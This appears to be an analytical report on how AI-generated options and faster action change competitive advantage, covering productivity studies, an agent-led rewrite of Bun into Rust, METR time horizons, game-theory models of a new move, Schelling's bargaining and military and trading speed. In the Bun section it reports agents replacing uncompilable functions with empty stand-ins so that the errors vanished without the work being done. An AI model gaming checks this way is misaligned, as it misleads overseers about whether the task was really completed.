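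The gain also depended on the age of the code repository. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Because this site had generous budgets and plenty of new code, its overall gain is closer to an upper limit for the industry than to an average.

### What happens when people carry out AI's ideas?

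The steps after generation also show which options were good. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues recruited 43 expert researchers and randomly assigned each to carry out an idea from either a human expert or a language model. In earlier studies, reviewers who read only the proposals had judged AI ideas more novel than those of human experts.

AI ideas lost their lead over human ideas once researchers carried them out. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the average effectiveness score for AI ideas fell from 6.00 to 4.13 afterwards, while the score for human ideas barely changed, from 4.83 to 4.78. AI ideas also lost more than human ideas on novelty, excitement and overall quality. Human ideas finished slightly ahead on effectiveness, but with so few projects the difference was not statistically significant, so the study does not show that people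 had better ideas.

Reviewers have to guess whether a method will work until the project is finished and they can look at the results. The AI system may have made this worse by how it chose its ideas. It generated 4,000 candidates per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. As with the ninety river plans, the highest scores partly reflect luck in the judging, and experiments then show which ideas only looked good.

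These mistakes are serious because the capacity to carry out ideas is usually scarce. A reviewer may reject an obviously bad idea in ten minutes, but a convincing one can take up weeks of a researcher's time and displace a better project. An organisation with many more options therefore needs either better judges or a way to test ideas quickly and at low cost. In this experiment, a system older than today's models generated the AI ideas, and people did all the testing. Agents that can run their own experiments would greatly reduce the time and money lost to failed ideas.

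### When agents do the work as well

In May 2026 AI agents translated Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs and has over 22 million downloads a month, into the programming language Rust. Most of Bun was written in another language, Zig, and it kept having memory errors that Rust would catch automatically. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had considered the translation impossible in practice. He estimated that translating the 535,496 lines of code by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features. "We never would've done that," he wrote in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026).

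With AI agents, the translation to Rust took 11 days and one supervising engineer. At the peak, about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once, and the job cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's listed prices. Moving to Rust had always been an option, and the agents made it practical. For many organisations, carrying out existing ideas may matter more than having new ones, since most have a long list of projects they agree are worthwhile but don't have time for.

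Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, had agents write down the rules, and tested the rules on three files before translating all 1,448. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others saw only the changes and looked for reasons they were wrong, and a fourth made corrections. When the agents had written all the code, none of it worked. Rust's compiler, which turns code into something a machine can run, reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided up and fixed. They then worked on the code until it passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million individual checks, on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

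He read outputs throughout and corrected the process when it went wrong. When agents began putting empty stand-ins in place of functions that would not compile, which removed the errors without doing the work, he changed the reviewers' instructions instead of repairing the code himself. The substitutions stopped within a few hours.

Sumner has a stake in the result he describes. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a version of its model that the public did not yet have. He does report failures, including 19 known faults that the translation introduced and the team later fixed. Willison (2026), an outsider, confirmed part of the story in July, when he found the new version of Bun inside his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He also noted that Bun's latest full release was still the old version from 12 May. The agents had finished translating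 the code on 14 May, so after more than two months the new version was available only as a preview and inside Anthropic's product. The team had used the time for 11 rounds of security review, among other things. The bottleneck had shifted from writing the code to gaining enough confidence to release it.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

One success does not show how often agents succeed. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures this with a "time horizon". It gives models tasks, records how long each would take a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5, with horizons doubling about every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent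 models by up to 20 percent.

By May, METR's estimate of the time horizon for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The figures therefore show a steep rise up to 16 hours but provide little evidence of how far later models have gone.

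A horizon of 16 hours means that an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person 16 hours, though the agent may finish much sooner. If a project consisted of ten such tasks, each depending on the last, an agent that never checked its work would complete the project about once in a thousand attempts. But if an automatic test caught each failure and the agent could try again, it would have a 97 percent chance of completing a single task within five attempts, or less if it repeated its mistakes.

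That calculation helps explain how agents with a time horizon of hours could finish a job that would take an engineer three years. Sumner's process broke the job into thousands of small pieces, and the agents used the compiler and the tests to find which pieces were still wrong. The old program also specified exactly what the new one should do. A company deciding which product to build, or a general deciding where to attack, has no such specification and no test to run. Agents will probably turn options into actions fastest where success is easy to check, which is true of a good deal of engineering but much less of strategy.

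### Which bottlenecks remain

Agents relieve the shortage of labour and make coordination easier, although they still need it. Two minutes into the main run, Sumner's agents were using commands that hid or discarded one another's unfinished work. A human team would have needed a meeting to sort this out, but Sumner only had to change one set of instructions, which every agent then followed.

A scientist who can write papers faster still needs people to read them, and their attention is harder to multiply. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that one author can now produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference committee can read in a reviewing cycle. Reviewers have also lost a quick way to decide which papers deserve their time, because good prose is no longer a sign that the author spent months on the work. Kostakos expects that AI will end up reviewing AI-written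 papers.

AI reviewers are already useful, but the evidence doesn't support replacing people with them yet. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists judged reviews of papers from the Nature group of journals. About 82 percent of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct, but a panel of three AI reviewers made only 46 percent of the specific criticisms that human reviewers made. The AI reviewers also repeated one another far more than people did, so adding a fourth or fifth would bring a less than proportional benefit. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Among survey respondents, 54 percent found the reviews useful, 49 percent thought they had missed points a human would have caught, and only 14 percent had changed their view of a paper because of one.

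Permission is partly under an actor's own control. The software company could decide that some code no longer needed a human reviewer, and a general can let junior officers approve more plans. The agents that worked alone in Demirer and colleagues' study could not publish a release, a restriction their makers could lift. But an actor can't itself lift a restriction set by an outside authority. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that an AI tool cut drafting time by about 97 percent for an application to test a new drug on people. In the United States, the regulator then normally has 30 days to examine the application before the trial can begin. A company with several promising drugs could file for all of them sooner, but it couldn't shorten the 30-day review.

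A drug trial that measures how patients are doing after a year takes at least a year, and troops still need hours to cross a river. AI can help indirectly by choosing options that need less physical work, such as a crossing point nearer the troops or a drug candidate less likely to fail after an expensive trial. Software teams have few such physical steps, so the large gains AI has brought them are a poor guide to how quickly a drug company or an army could act.

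## How much is an extra move worth against a capable opponent?

An action can be completed and still fail because the other side was ready for it. If the river commander gains a new way to cross, such as the forty small boats, and the enemy learns of it, the enemy can move guns to the beaches where small boats could land. The boats will then succeed less often than they would have as a surprise, but moving the guns may make an ordinary crossing easier. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can measure both effects in simple cases.

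### Zero-sum games and their value

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum if a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. A player who always throws Rock will soon lose every round to an opponent who throws Paper, so good players make themselves unpredictable by using a mixed strategy, which is a set of probabilities for choosing among their moves at random.

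Two strategies form an equilibrium when neither player can do better by changing only their own. In the rock-paper-scissors equilibrium, both players throw each move a third of the time. Every move then earns 0 on average, so neither player gains by switching.

The value of a zero-sum game is the average payoff per round to one player when both play as well as possible. Rock-paper-scissors has a value of 0. John von Neumann proved that every zero-sum game with a finite number of moves has a value. One player can guarantee at least that much on average, whatever the opponent does, and the opponent can prevent them from getting more. As *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* explains, a player with a good mixed strategy can announce it in advance without losing anything, because the opponent learns the probabilities but still can't predict the next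 move.

### One player gets Dynamite

Lohn uses this framework to estimate what a powerful new move is worth. One player gets Dynamite, which beats Rock and Paper and loses to Scissors, while the opponent has only the usual three moves. Dynamite does everything Paper does and also beats Paper, so its holder has no reason to throw Paper again. In effect, Dynamite replaces Paper and changes only one of the nine pairings, turning a draw against the opponent's Paper into a win.

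| Holder's payoff | Opponent throws Scissors | Opponent throws Rock | Opponent throws Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder throws Scissors | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Holder throws Rock | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Holder throws Dynamite | −1 | +1 | +1 |

If the opponent kept throwing each move a third of the time, the holder could throw Dynamite every round and win two rounds in three while losing the other, for an average gain of 1/3 per round. A capable opponent would notice and throw more Scissors. The holder would then throw Rock to beat Scissors, giving the opponent a reason to throw some Paper.

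The adjustments stop when the holder earns the same average payoff, v, whatever the opponent throws. Let s, r and d be the probabilities that the holder throws Scissors, Rock and Dynamite. Against Scissors, the holder wins with Rock and loses with Dynamite, so the average payoff is r − d. Against Rock it is d − s, and against Paper it is s − r + d. Setting the first two payoffs equal to v gives r = d + v and s = d − v. The third payoff then becomes d − 2v, which must also equal v, so d = 3v, r = 4v and s = 2v. The probabilities add up to 1, so 9v = 1 and v = 1/9.

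The holder therefore throws Scissors 2/9 of the time, Rock 4/9 and Dynamite 3/9, and the value of the game is 1/9. By the same method, the opponent throws Scissors 4/9 of the time, Rock 2/9 and Paper 3/9. Over 81 rounds, the holder would on average win 37, lose 28 and draw 16. If each draw counts as half a win, the holder's win rate is 55.6 percent, compared with 50 percent before.

The holder throws Dynamite exactly as often as they used to throw Paper. They throw Rock more often than before, because the threat of Dynamite makes the opponent throw more Scissors. Of the holder's nine net wins in those 81 rounds, four come from Rock, three from Dynamite and two from Scissors. Lohn compares this to basketball, where putting two defenders on the best player leaves a teammate free to score.

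Adjusting cuts the opponent's average loss from 1/3 to 1/9, so in this game the new move earns a third as much against a capable opponent as against one who keeps playing as before.

Lohn concludes that usage can be a poor guide to value. A company that charges for each use of its AI system might earn little from a customer who benefits mostly because rivals have to prepare for it. Similarly, an army that judges a new weapon by how often it fires it could underestimate the weapon's value.

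### Is the gain smaller in larger games?

Most contests offer more than three moves. Lohn's main extension is a ring in which each move beats one opposing move, loses to one and draws with the rest. Dynamite loses to one opposing move, draws with some and beats a run of neighbouring ones. Its value to the holder is

v = 2(m − k) / (km(m − k + 2)).

Here k is one more than the number of opposing moves that Dynamite loses to or draws with, and m is the number of moves the holder actually uses, including Dynamite. In the three-move game, Scissors is the only move Dynamite doesn't beat, so k is 2 and m is 3, which gives 2/18, or 1/9 as before.

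Lohn writes in his summary that the value falls further in games with more than three moves. His formula supports this only if the number of moves Dynamite beats stays fixed as the game grows. With four moves and a Dynamite that beats three of them, k is still 2 and the value is 4/32, or 1/8, which is higher than 1/9. The 1/8 figure is this report's calculation, and solving the four-move game directly gives the same answer. The table extends the calculation to other game sizes, with each draw counted as half a win in the win rates.

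| Moves per player | Value if Dynamite beats two | Win rate | Value if Dynamite beats all but one | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/9 | 55.6% | 1/9 | 55.6% |
| 4 | 1/18 | 52.8% | 1/8 | 56.3% |
| 5 | 1/30 | 51.7% | 1/8 | 56.3% |
| 10 | 1/135 | 50.4% | 1/8 | 56.3% |

The summary is right about a specialised tool, which matters less as the contest offers more alternatives, but wrong about a tool so versatile that it beats almost everything the opponent might do. Even so, 1/8 is the highest value the formula can give. A Dynamite that nothing could beat would win every round, but a single countermove limits its holder to a win rate of about 56 percent. The number of things a new AI system can do may therefore matter less than whether an opponent can find one reliable counter to it.

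Beating more moves also stops helping after a point. By this reference's calculation, the value for a given k is highest when m = k + √(2k). Lohn gives one move fewer, k + √(2k) − 1. He differentiates his formula correctly but seems to make a mistake in solving for where the derivative is zero. The difference hardly matters in a game with hundreds of moves, but at k = 2 his result is three moves, although the value is higher at four.

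Suppose Dynamite can't beat seven of the opposing moves, so that k is 8. The holder then does best with twelve moves, eleven ordinary ones and Dynamite, and the value is 1/72. Dynamite beats five opposing moves in this case, but it would be worth no more if it beat 500. Reducing the unbeaten moves from seven to six would raise the value by about 25 percent. A developer would therefore do better to fix a weakness than to add another strength.

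For large games in which Dynamite fails to beat many moves, Lohn simplifies the formula to v ≈ 2/k², so doubling the number of unbeaten moves, k, cuts the value to about a quarter. The approximation is good only when k is very large. At k = 8 it gives 1/32, more than twice the exact value, and at k = 100 it is still about 30 percent too high.

Dynamite becomes rarer as well as less valuable. In the twelve-move case, the holder throws it about once in 24 rounds, roughly half as often as the average ordinary move. If the ring had thirty moves, the holder would stop using eighteen ordinary ones, even though none of them is always a worse choice than Dynamite. Lohn suggests that AI could make tools and jobs obsolete in this less obvious way.

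However, capable opponents may also use an extra move often. Lohn also gave both players a Dynamite in a five-move game, Rock-Paper-Scissors-Lizard-Spock, where it loses to Rock, draws with Paper and beats the other three. He reports an equilibrium in which the players throw Dynamite one time in eight and never throw Lizard or Spock. But the game has other equilibria. If both players throw Paper half the time and Dynamite half the time, neither can gain by changing, and Lizard and Spock still go unused.

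### New moves without a ready-made counter

Every move in Lohn's ring has a counter, which may make new moves look less valuable than they are. Morrison (2013), in *From bocce to positivity*, studied games without this structure. He filled the payoff table at random, with each pairing of moves equally likely to favour either player, and calculated how often the game as a whole favours the player with more moves.

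If the first player has *a* moves and the second has *b*, the probability that the game favours the first is that of getting fewer than *a* heads in *a* + *b* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With three moves each, it is 50 percent. If the first player has four moves against three, it is 42/64, or about 66 percent. With ninety against three, it is almost exactly 100 percent.

A probability of 66 percent means that about two thirds of such games give the player with four moves some advantage, which may be tiny, not that this player wins two thirds of the time. In Lohn's game, the holder of the extra move always has an advantage, and its size is 1/9. Morrison's result is still more encouraging for an actor with many options, because it suggests that a large enough collection will almost always contain some that the opponent can't answer well.

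But the actor needs very few of them. In any zero-sum game, a player whose opponent has three moves can play perfectly with at most three of their own. If the enemy can defend the river in three ways, the commander needs at most three of the ninety plans, provided they are the right ones. *Aspects of a phase transition in high-dimensional random geometry* (2021) reports a similar pattern in large random games with many moves on both sides, where each player's best strategy leaves a sizeable share of the available moves unused.

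So the value of ninety plans is the chance to pick three good ones. Morrison's model treats each new move as an independent draw, so it probably overstates that chance when the plans come from a single AI model, because such plans tend to be similar.

### When both players have Dynamite

If both players in the three-move game get Dynamite, neither has any reason to throw Paper. The game becomes Rock, Scissors and Dynamite, with the same pattern of wins and losses as before and a value of 0, so neither player is better off for having a better move.

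Lohn also examined the case of two unequal versions, which he considers more realistic because no country can completely prevent a rival from getting AI. In a seven-move game, the stronger player's Dynamite beats three opposing moves and is worth 1/35 against an opponent with no Dynamite. Lohn then gave the opponent a weaker version that beats only two moves, and the result depended on which two.

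Both of his examples had one target in common. The stronger Dynamite loses to only one countermove, and the stronger player has only one move that beats that countermove. The weaker Dynamite beats that move, which makes the countermove safer to use.

In the first example, the other target was a move that beats something the stronger Dynamite also beats, so the stronger player could stop using that move and rely on Dynamite instead. The stronger player's advantage shrank from 1/35 to 1/45.

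In the second example, the other target was a move that the stronger Dynamite could not replace. That move had also protected the only move that beats the weaker Dynamite. The value fell to −1/56, so the player with the stronger Dynamite lost slightly more often than they won.

The margin is small, with a win rate of 49.1 percent, and Lohn chose the arrangement to show that such a reversal is possible, not how often one would occur. Still, the result is a good reason not to judge rivals' AI systems by counting their capabilities. A modest system that attacks the one thing a rival depends on may be worth more than a broader system that duplicates what its owner could already do.

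A weaker version of Dynamite can also help just by narrowing the gap. In a different seven-move layout, Lohn improved the weaker Dynamite so that it beat two moves instead of one. The stronger player's advantage fell from 1/28 to 1/33, and each player stopped using a different ordinary move.

### How an extra option can hurt its owner

Lohn concludes that new capabilities can have "limited, or even negative value". In the games he solves, the negative result comes from the opponent's new move. The stronger player would have done no better without their own extra move, Dynamite.

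In a zero-sum game, an extra option can never lower the value of the game for the player who gets it. A player with a strategy that guarantees 1/9 can ignore a new move and still guarantee 1/9, even if the opponent knows about the move and prepares for it. This assumes that the option uses up no time or other resources and that the player chooses well. A staff that spends fifteen hours checking ninety plans has lost that time, and one that picks a bad plan over a good one is worse off for having had the choice.

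When both sides can lose together, even a free option can harm someone who chooses perfectly. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller would rather accept $16,000 than lose the sale, but holds out because he knows the buyer would pay more. The buyer then makes a public, legally binding bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000.

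A price of $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this and has to take $16,000 or find another buyer. By making it too expensive for himself to pay more, the buyer gains up to $4,000.

Schelling writes that "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". If a buyer has bet a third person that he won't pay more than a certain price, releasing him from the bet would hurt him, because the seller could then hold out for more. Schelling points out that the seller could find the third person and offer a small sum to release the buyer.

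The buyer and seller are not playing a zero-sum game, because both lose if the sale falls through. The threat of a failed sale makes the commitment work. In rock-paper-scissors, no outcome is bad for both players, so neither player can threaten the other or gain by giving up a move.

Schelling saw the same tactic in real negotiations. Union officials who want $2 an hour and expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that any negotiator who settles for much less than $2 is incompetent. The officials can then truthfully tell the employer that they would lose their jobs if they compromised. An American negotiator whose terms are fixed by law can also hold firm if Congress won't meet in time to change them.

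The tactic is risky because the other side may not see or believe the commitment, and both sides may commit at once. If a buyer and seller each post a letter with a binding final offer before receiving the other's, the offers may be incompatible and neither can back down. Some also doubt that real conflicts follow this logic closely. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) criticises Schelling's work on bargaining as typical of an American tendency to replace political insight and diplomacy with technical fixes and military force.

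In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling discusses the idea that an actor with fewer options can have the stronger bargaining position, provided that the other side knows it. This applies quite directly to AI that multiplies options. A negotiator known to have software that can find ninety acceptable compromises will struggle to convince anyone that only one is possible. Rivals may take a government's threat less seriously if it has many ways to back out.

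### What the model leaves out

Lohn presents his game as a simple baseline for more complicated contests. Winning a round doesn't help a player in the next one, whereas in war a captured bridge can make the next attack easier, and in business profits can pay for another shop. A small advantage per round also matters more when the score adds up over many rounds. A player with an advantage of 1/9 would be ahead after 100 rounds about 88 percent of the time, while a general with the same advantage who fights one decisive battle has only a 55.6 percent chance of winning.

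The model also gives every win and loss the same weight, and the results are sensitive to this. If each win with Dynamite counted for two, the value of the three-move game would rise from 1/9 to 1/4, although the holder would throw Dynamite less often, a quarter of the time. If each loss with Dynamite counted for two instead, the new move would be worth nothing, because the opponent could hold the value at zero by throwing Rock, Paper and Scissors equally often. A cheap drone that can sink a warship may resemble the first case, and the expensive warship may resemble the second.

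Lohn's players also find their best strategies without effort, which real opponents may not be able to do. *Computational Asymmetry in Strategic Bayesian Networks* (Benthall and Chuang, 2018) studies the case where one player can't. A computer draws a zero-sum game at random, and both players have the same moves and payoffs. One player has enough computing power to find an equilibrium strategy for any game, while the other has too little to find a good reply every time.

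The stronger player, who moves first, provably gains on average. In some games the weaker player happens to reply well and the result is even, but in others the reply is a mistake and the stronger player profits from it. The proof doesn't establish how large the gain is, but it does show that AI can bring an advantage over a slower-thinking opponent without adding any moves, by making better use of the moves both sides already have.

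A player with a new move can gain most from an opponent who is slow to adjust, but only by taking a risk. A holder who keeps to the equilibrium strategy earns 1/9 per round even if the opponent never changes. To earn the full 1/3, the holder has to throw Dynamite every time, and an opponent who has quietly switched to Scissors will win every round. If the holder can tell when the opponent has adjusted, each round of delay is worth an extra 2/9. Compared with a capable opponent, one who takes nine rounds to respond gives away two more wins, and one who takes ninety gives away twenty more.

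## What does an actor gain by acting more often than its rival?

Both players in rock-paper-scissors throw once per round, so neither can get ahead by acting more often. Chess shows what extra turns are worth when the moves stay the same. Suppose White moves twice each turn and Black moves once. White brings a knight from b1 to c3 and on to b5, from where it can reach the black king in two more jumps, through c7 or d6. Black has one move in between, and none of the nineteen available captures the knight or gets the king off its square. White takes the king on the second turn. (This assumes that White may play on after giving check with the first of the two moves.)

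Giving White new kinds of moves would help much less than giving it a double turn. If White's queen could also jump like a knight, it would be formidable, but Black could still answer every move. The double turn wins because White completes a two-step attack before Black can respond to the first step. A single extra turn is also worth far less than an extra turn every time. White already moves first in ordinary chess, and Lohn (2020) wrote in *What Chess Can Teach Us About the Future of AI and War* that technology has made the weaker starting position less of a disadvantage.

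In *AI and Wargaming*, a study for the British defence ministry, Goodman, Risi and Lucas (2020) also count the actions open to a player at each move separately from the number of decisions in a game. They multiply the two for a rough measure of complexity.

An extra turn helps only an actor who does well with it. In the three-move game, the player without Dynamite falls behind by an average of 1/9 of a win per round, so speeding up play from nine rounds to ninety would raise that player's expected deficit from one win to ten.

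### Boyd's cycle

John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a military theorist, made the best-known case for speed in war. He devised the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A side observes by gathering information and orients itself by interpreting that information using its training, experience and expectations. It then decides and acts, which changes what both sides observe next. Boyd gave most weight to orientation, because a side that misreads its situation will choose badly no matter how fast it is.

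Boyd argued that the side with the faster cycle can make the other side's decisions obsolete before they take effect. Suppose the enemy at the river needs twelve hours after a report of boats to move its guns to the right beach, and the commander can move the boats every four hours. By the time the guns arrive, the boats have moved three times. After a few rounds, the enemy's officers may stop trusting their own reports, and Boyd expected such confusion to defeat an army as surely as losses would.

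The benefit depends heavily on how the actor's cycle compares with its rival's. If the commander needed thirteen hours to move the boats, the guns would arrive before the boats got away. Cutting that time to eleven hours would let the boats escape, but cutting it from four hours to two might add little.

Several American studies apply this reasoning to AI. *Mosaic Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, proposes that US forces win by deciding faster and better than their adversaries and confronting them with several dilemmas at once, instead of wearing them down. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, claims that AI already cuts decision times from days to minutes.

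In *Effects of AI-Enhanced Decision-Making on Air Force Doctrine*, Major Matthew White, an Air Force engineer, imagined a war in which only one side has AI and strikes targets before the enemy can prepare countermeasures. He conceded that keeping a person in the approval process would reduce this advantage, and that the faster side might use up its electronics and munitions before industry could replace them. Because the essay is a thought experiment, it shows how the advantage could work but doesn't establish how large it would be.

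### Fast decisions on bad information

A faster side also reacts sooner to false signals. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* summarises the RAND report by Burdette and colleagues, who expect armies to use AI as "fog of war machines" that would coordinate decoys, generate fake radio traffic and time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage. The searching side would have AI too, but combining reports from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is always both exact and fast on large problems. More computing power also can't supply information that no sensor collected.

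Suppose an army doubles its strikes from ten a day to twenty, and the share that hit a worthwhile target falls from 80 percent to 50 percent. Its successes rise from eight a day to ten, but its mistakes rise from two to ten. Whether the army should accept that depends on how much harm a mistake does. A wasted drone may be tolerable, but a strike on civilians is a disaster and can also drive allies away. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, therefore expects decision advantage to depend less on processing more information than on turning data into understanding.

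The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz called the many small difficulties that make simple things hard in war "friction". Automation removes some of them but adds others, since someone has to maintain the data feeds, settle conflicts between systems and work out why a recommendation looks odd. Lindsay (2023) warned that institutionalised automation can bring "unmanageable administrative complexity" in long, limited conflicts. If that happens, running the AI takes up some of the time it saves in planning.

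Speed may also make wars more likely. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* observes that wars often begin when an aggressor believes a new technology will bring a quick and fairly easy victory, and suggests that AI may be especially likely to encourage this belief. Once fighting begins, leaders who expect an attack within minutes have less time to find out whether an incident was an accident.

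A single commander can read and approve only so much, so a faster army may have to delegate. White recommended giving lower ranks more authority when the enemy has AI. Burdette and colleagues expect armies with AI to keep using "mission command", in which senior leaders set objectives and local units choose how to reach them. Front-line units and their headquarters each know things the other doesn't, and better software at either end will not completely change that.

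### Ninety attempts at the same target

Acting more often also gives an actor more chances to succeed at one thing. Suppose each attempt to break into a computer network has a 1 percent chance of success. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance per attempt. Three attempts give about a 3 percent chance, and ninety give about 60 percent.

These are the same figures as for ninety untested plans, but attempts have an advantage because the attacker doesn't have to recognise the good one in advance, as a staff choosing among plans does. An attacker with the resources for ninety attempts can make them all and see which one works.

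The defender can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses. If the repairs cut the attacker's chance of success per attempt thirtyfold, to about 0.033 percent, ninety attempts have about a 3 percent chance of at least one success, as three attempts had before the repairs. The expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance per attempt, so the thirtyfold drop in that chance offsets the thirtyfold increase in attempts.

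| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 3 attempts | At least one success in 90 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.033% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 1% | 3% | 60% |
| 10% | 27% | almost 100% |

A slow attacker may still get in eventually. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes three attempts a day waits 33 days on average, and one who makes ninety waits just over one day. The difference matters most when the opportunity has a deadline. If the defender replaces the whole system every week, the slow attacker has about a 19 percent chance of getting in before the next replacement, while the fast one is almost certain to.

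All these figures assume that the attempts are independent, so that one failure doesn't change the odds of the next attempt. Attempts that rely on the same weakness are not independent. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the network has a certain flaw, and each attempt has a 10 percent chance of finding it if it exists. The average chance per attempt is still 1 percent, but the chance that at least one of ninety attempts succeeds is now only about 10 percent, because 90 percent of the time the flaw doesn't exist.

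The defender can also learn from each failure. If each failed attempt lets the defender cut the next attempt's chance of success by 5 percent of its current value, the chance of at least one success in ninety attempts drops from 60 percent to about 18 percent, and further attempts, however many, would barely raise it. The attacker can benefit from learning too, as when a burglar finds out on the first night where the dog sleeps and has better odds on the second.

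A defender can sometimes limit the number of attempts. If a cash machine keeps the card after three wrong PINs, a thief who can guess a thousand PINs a second has no advantage over one who guesses slowly.

### AlphaStar's action limits

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Players don't take turns, so one with faster hands gets more moves. In December 2018 AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat two professional players, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, five games to none each.

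According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the program averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for Komincz and 678 for Wünsch, and took an average of 350 milliseconds to react. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking.

But an average can hide short bursts of activity. A player who makes 100 actions a minute for nine minutes and 1,500 in the tenth averages 240 a minute, although the burst may decide the battle. Five days after its announcement, DeepMind clarified that AlphaStar's effective actions had sometimes come in faster bursts than either man's. Wünsch's total was also inflated, because he used keys that repeat a command rapidly.

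AlphaStar could also see every visible unit on the map at once, while its opponents had to move a camera. Komincz later beat a prototype that had to use the camera, but DeepMind had trained that version for only seven days, so the result doesn't isolate the camera's effect. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought critics were mostly right to credit AlphaStar's wins to superhuman speed and accuracy, but found it hard to determine how much these advantages had mattered.

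DeepMind then put tighter limits on a new version. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, explains that StarCraft's designers had human limits in mind, so removing those limits would change the game. Packt's *DeepMind AI's AlphaStar achieves Grandmaster level in StarCraft II with 99.8% efficiency* gives the cap as 22 distinct actions every five seconds, which allows at most 264 a minute and restricts bursts as well as the average. AlphaStar still ranked above 99.8 percent of officially ranked human players, so it did not need superhuman speed to play very well. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI*, it could not beat the very best players.

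Vinyals and colleagues also varied the cap on actions in a simplified setting, with one map and the same faction on both sides. Versions with a lower cap played significantly worse, but versions with a higher cap also played worse, which surprised the researchers. They suggested that the higher-cap versions had spent more of their training learning to control individual units precisely and less of it learning a range of strategies. A perfect player could ignore the extra actions, but one that is still learning can end up worse off if speed brings it easy wins and it stops looking for better strategies.

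Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, saw a similar tendency in other game-playing AI. OpenAI Five, a team of programs that played the battle game Dota 2, had a 200-millisecond delay to match human reactions, but it still countered attacks faster than people could and constantly pressured its opponents. It won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 online games. But when OpenAI let an audience choose a weak set of characters for it, the programs kept using familiar tactics that were no longer suitable. Scharre concluded that such systems seem to rely on their skill in small fights, perhaps at the expense of long-term planning, and that their trouble with unfamiliar conditions could be fatal in war.

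### Races on stock exchanges

Financial markets offer much better data on speed because exchanges record every order. A typical exchange handles orders one at a time in the order they arrive, so a trader who is a millionth of a second ahead can take the whole profit.

Suppose a fund that trades near New York tracks the same shares as a futures contract that trades in Chicago. When the Chicago price jumps, a firm still offering the fund at its old price stands to lose money. It rushes to cancel the offer while other firms rush to accept it. If five other firms try to buy and all six are equally fast, the firm that made the offer loses the race five times in six. Such firms cover these losses by quoting slightly worse prices to everyone.

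Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, measured how long opportunities of this kind lasted between Chicago and New York. The median fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit from each one stayed about the same. Because traders kept getting faster, a firm needed more speed each year just to keep its chance of winning. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links were soon faster.

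Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained London Stock Exchange records that included failed orders, so they could see who lost each race as well as who won. Races happened about once a minute in the shares of each of Britain's 100 largest listed companies. They most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they accounted for about a fifth of all trading volume.

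Six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of the wins, which suggests that nearly all other firms were too slow to compete. The same six also accounted for more than 80 percent of the losses, because they were mostly racing each other. Being fast enough to compete did not make a firm the regular winner. If the six had shared their wins equally, each would have won about one race in seven.

An average race was worth only about half a tick, the smallest step by which a price can change. Aquilina and colleagues nevertheless estimated that the total at stake in the world's stock markets was about $5 billion a year. Very small gains add up when an actor can repeat them every minute across hundreds of shares. (Being first into a new market is a different kind of lead, because it happens only once.)

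Much of the value of speed here comes from a rule that an exchange could change. Budish and colleagues proposed matching orders in batches, for example every tenth of a second. A trader one millisecond faster than a rival would then benefit only if news arrived in the last millisecond before the deadline, or about 1 percent of the time. Armies have no exchange to impose such a rule, but physical delays sometimes have a similar effect. A convoy that leaves only at dawn gains nothing from having its orders ready at midnight rather than at four.

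### Is it better to have faster weapons or more of them?

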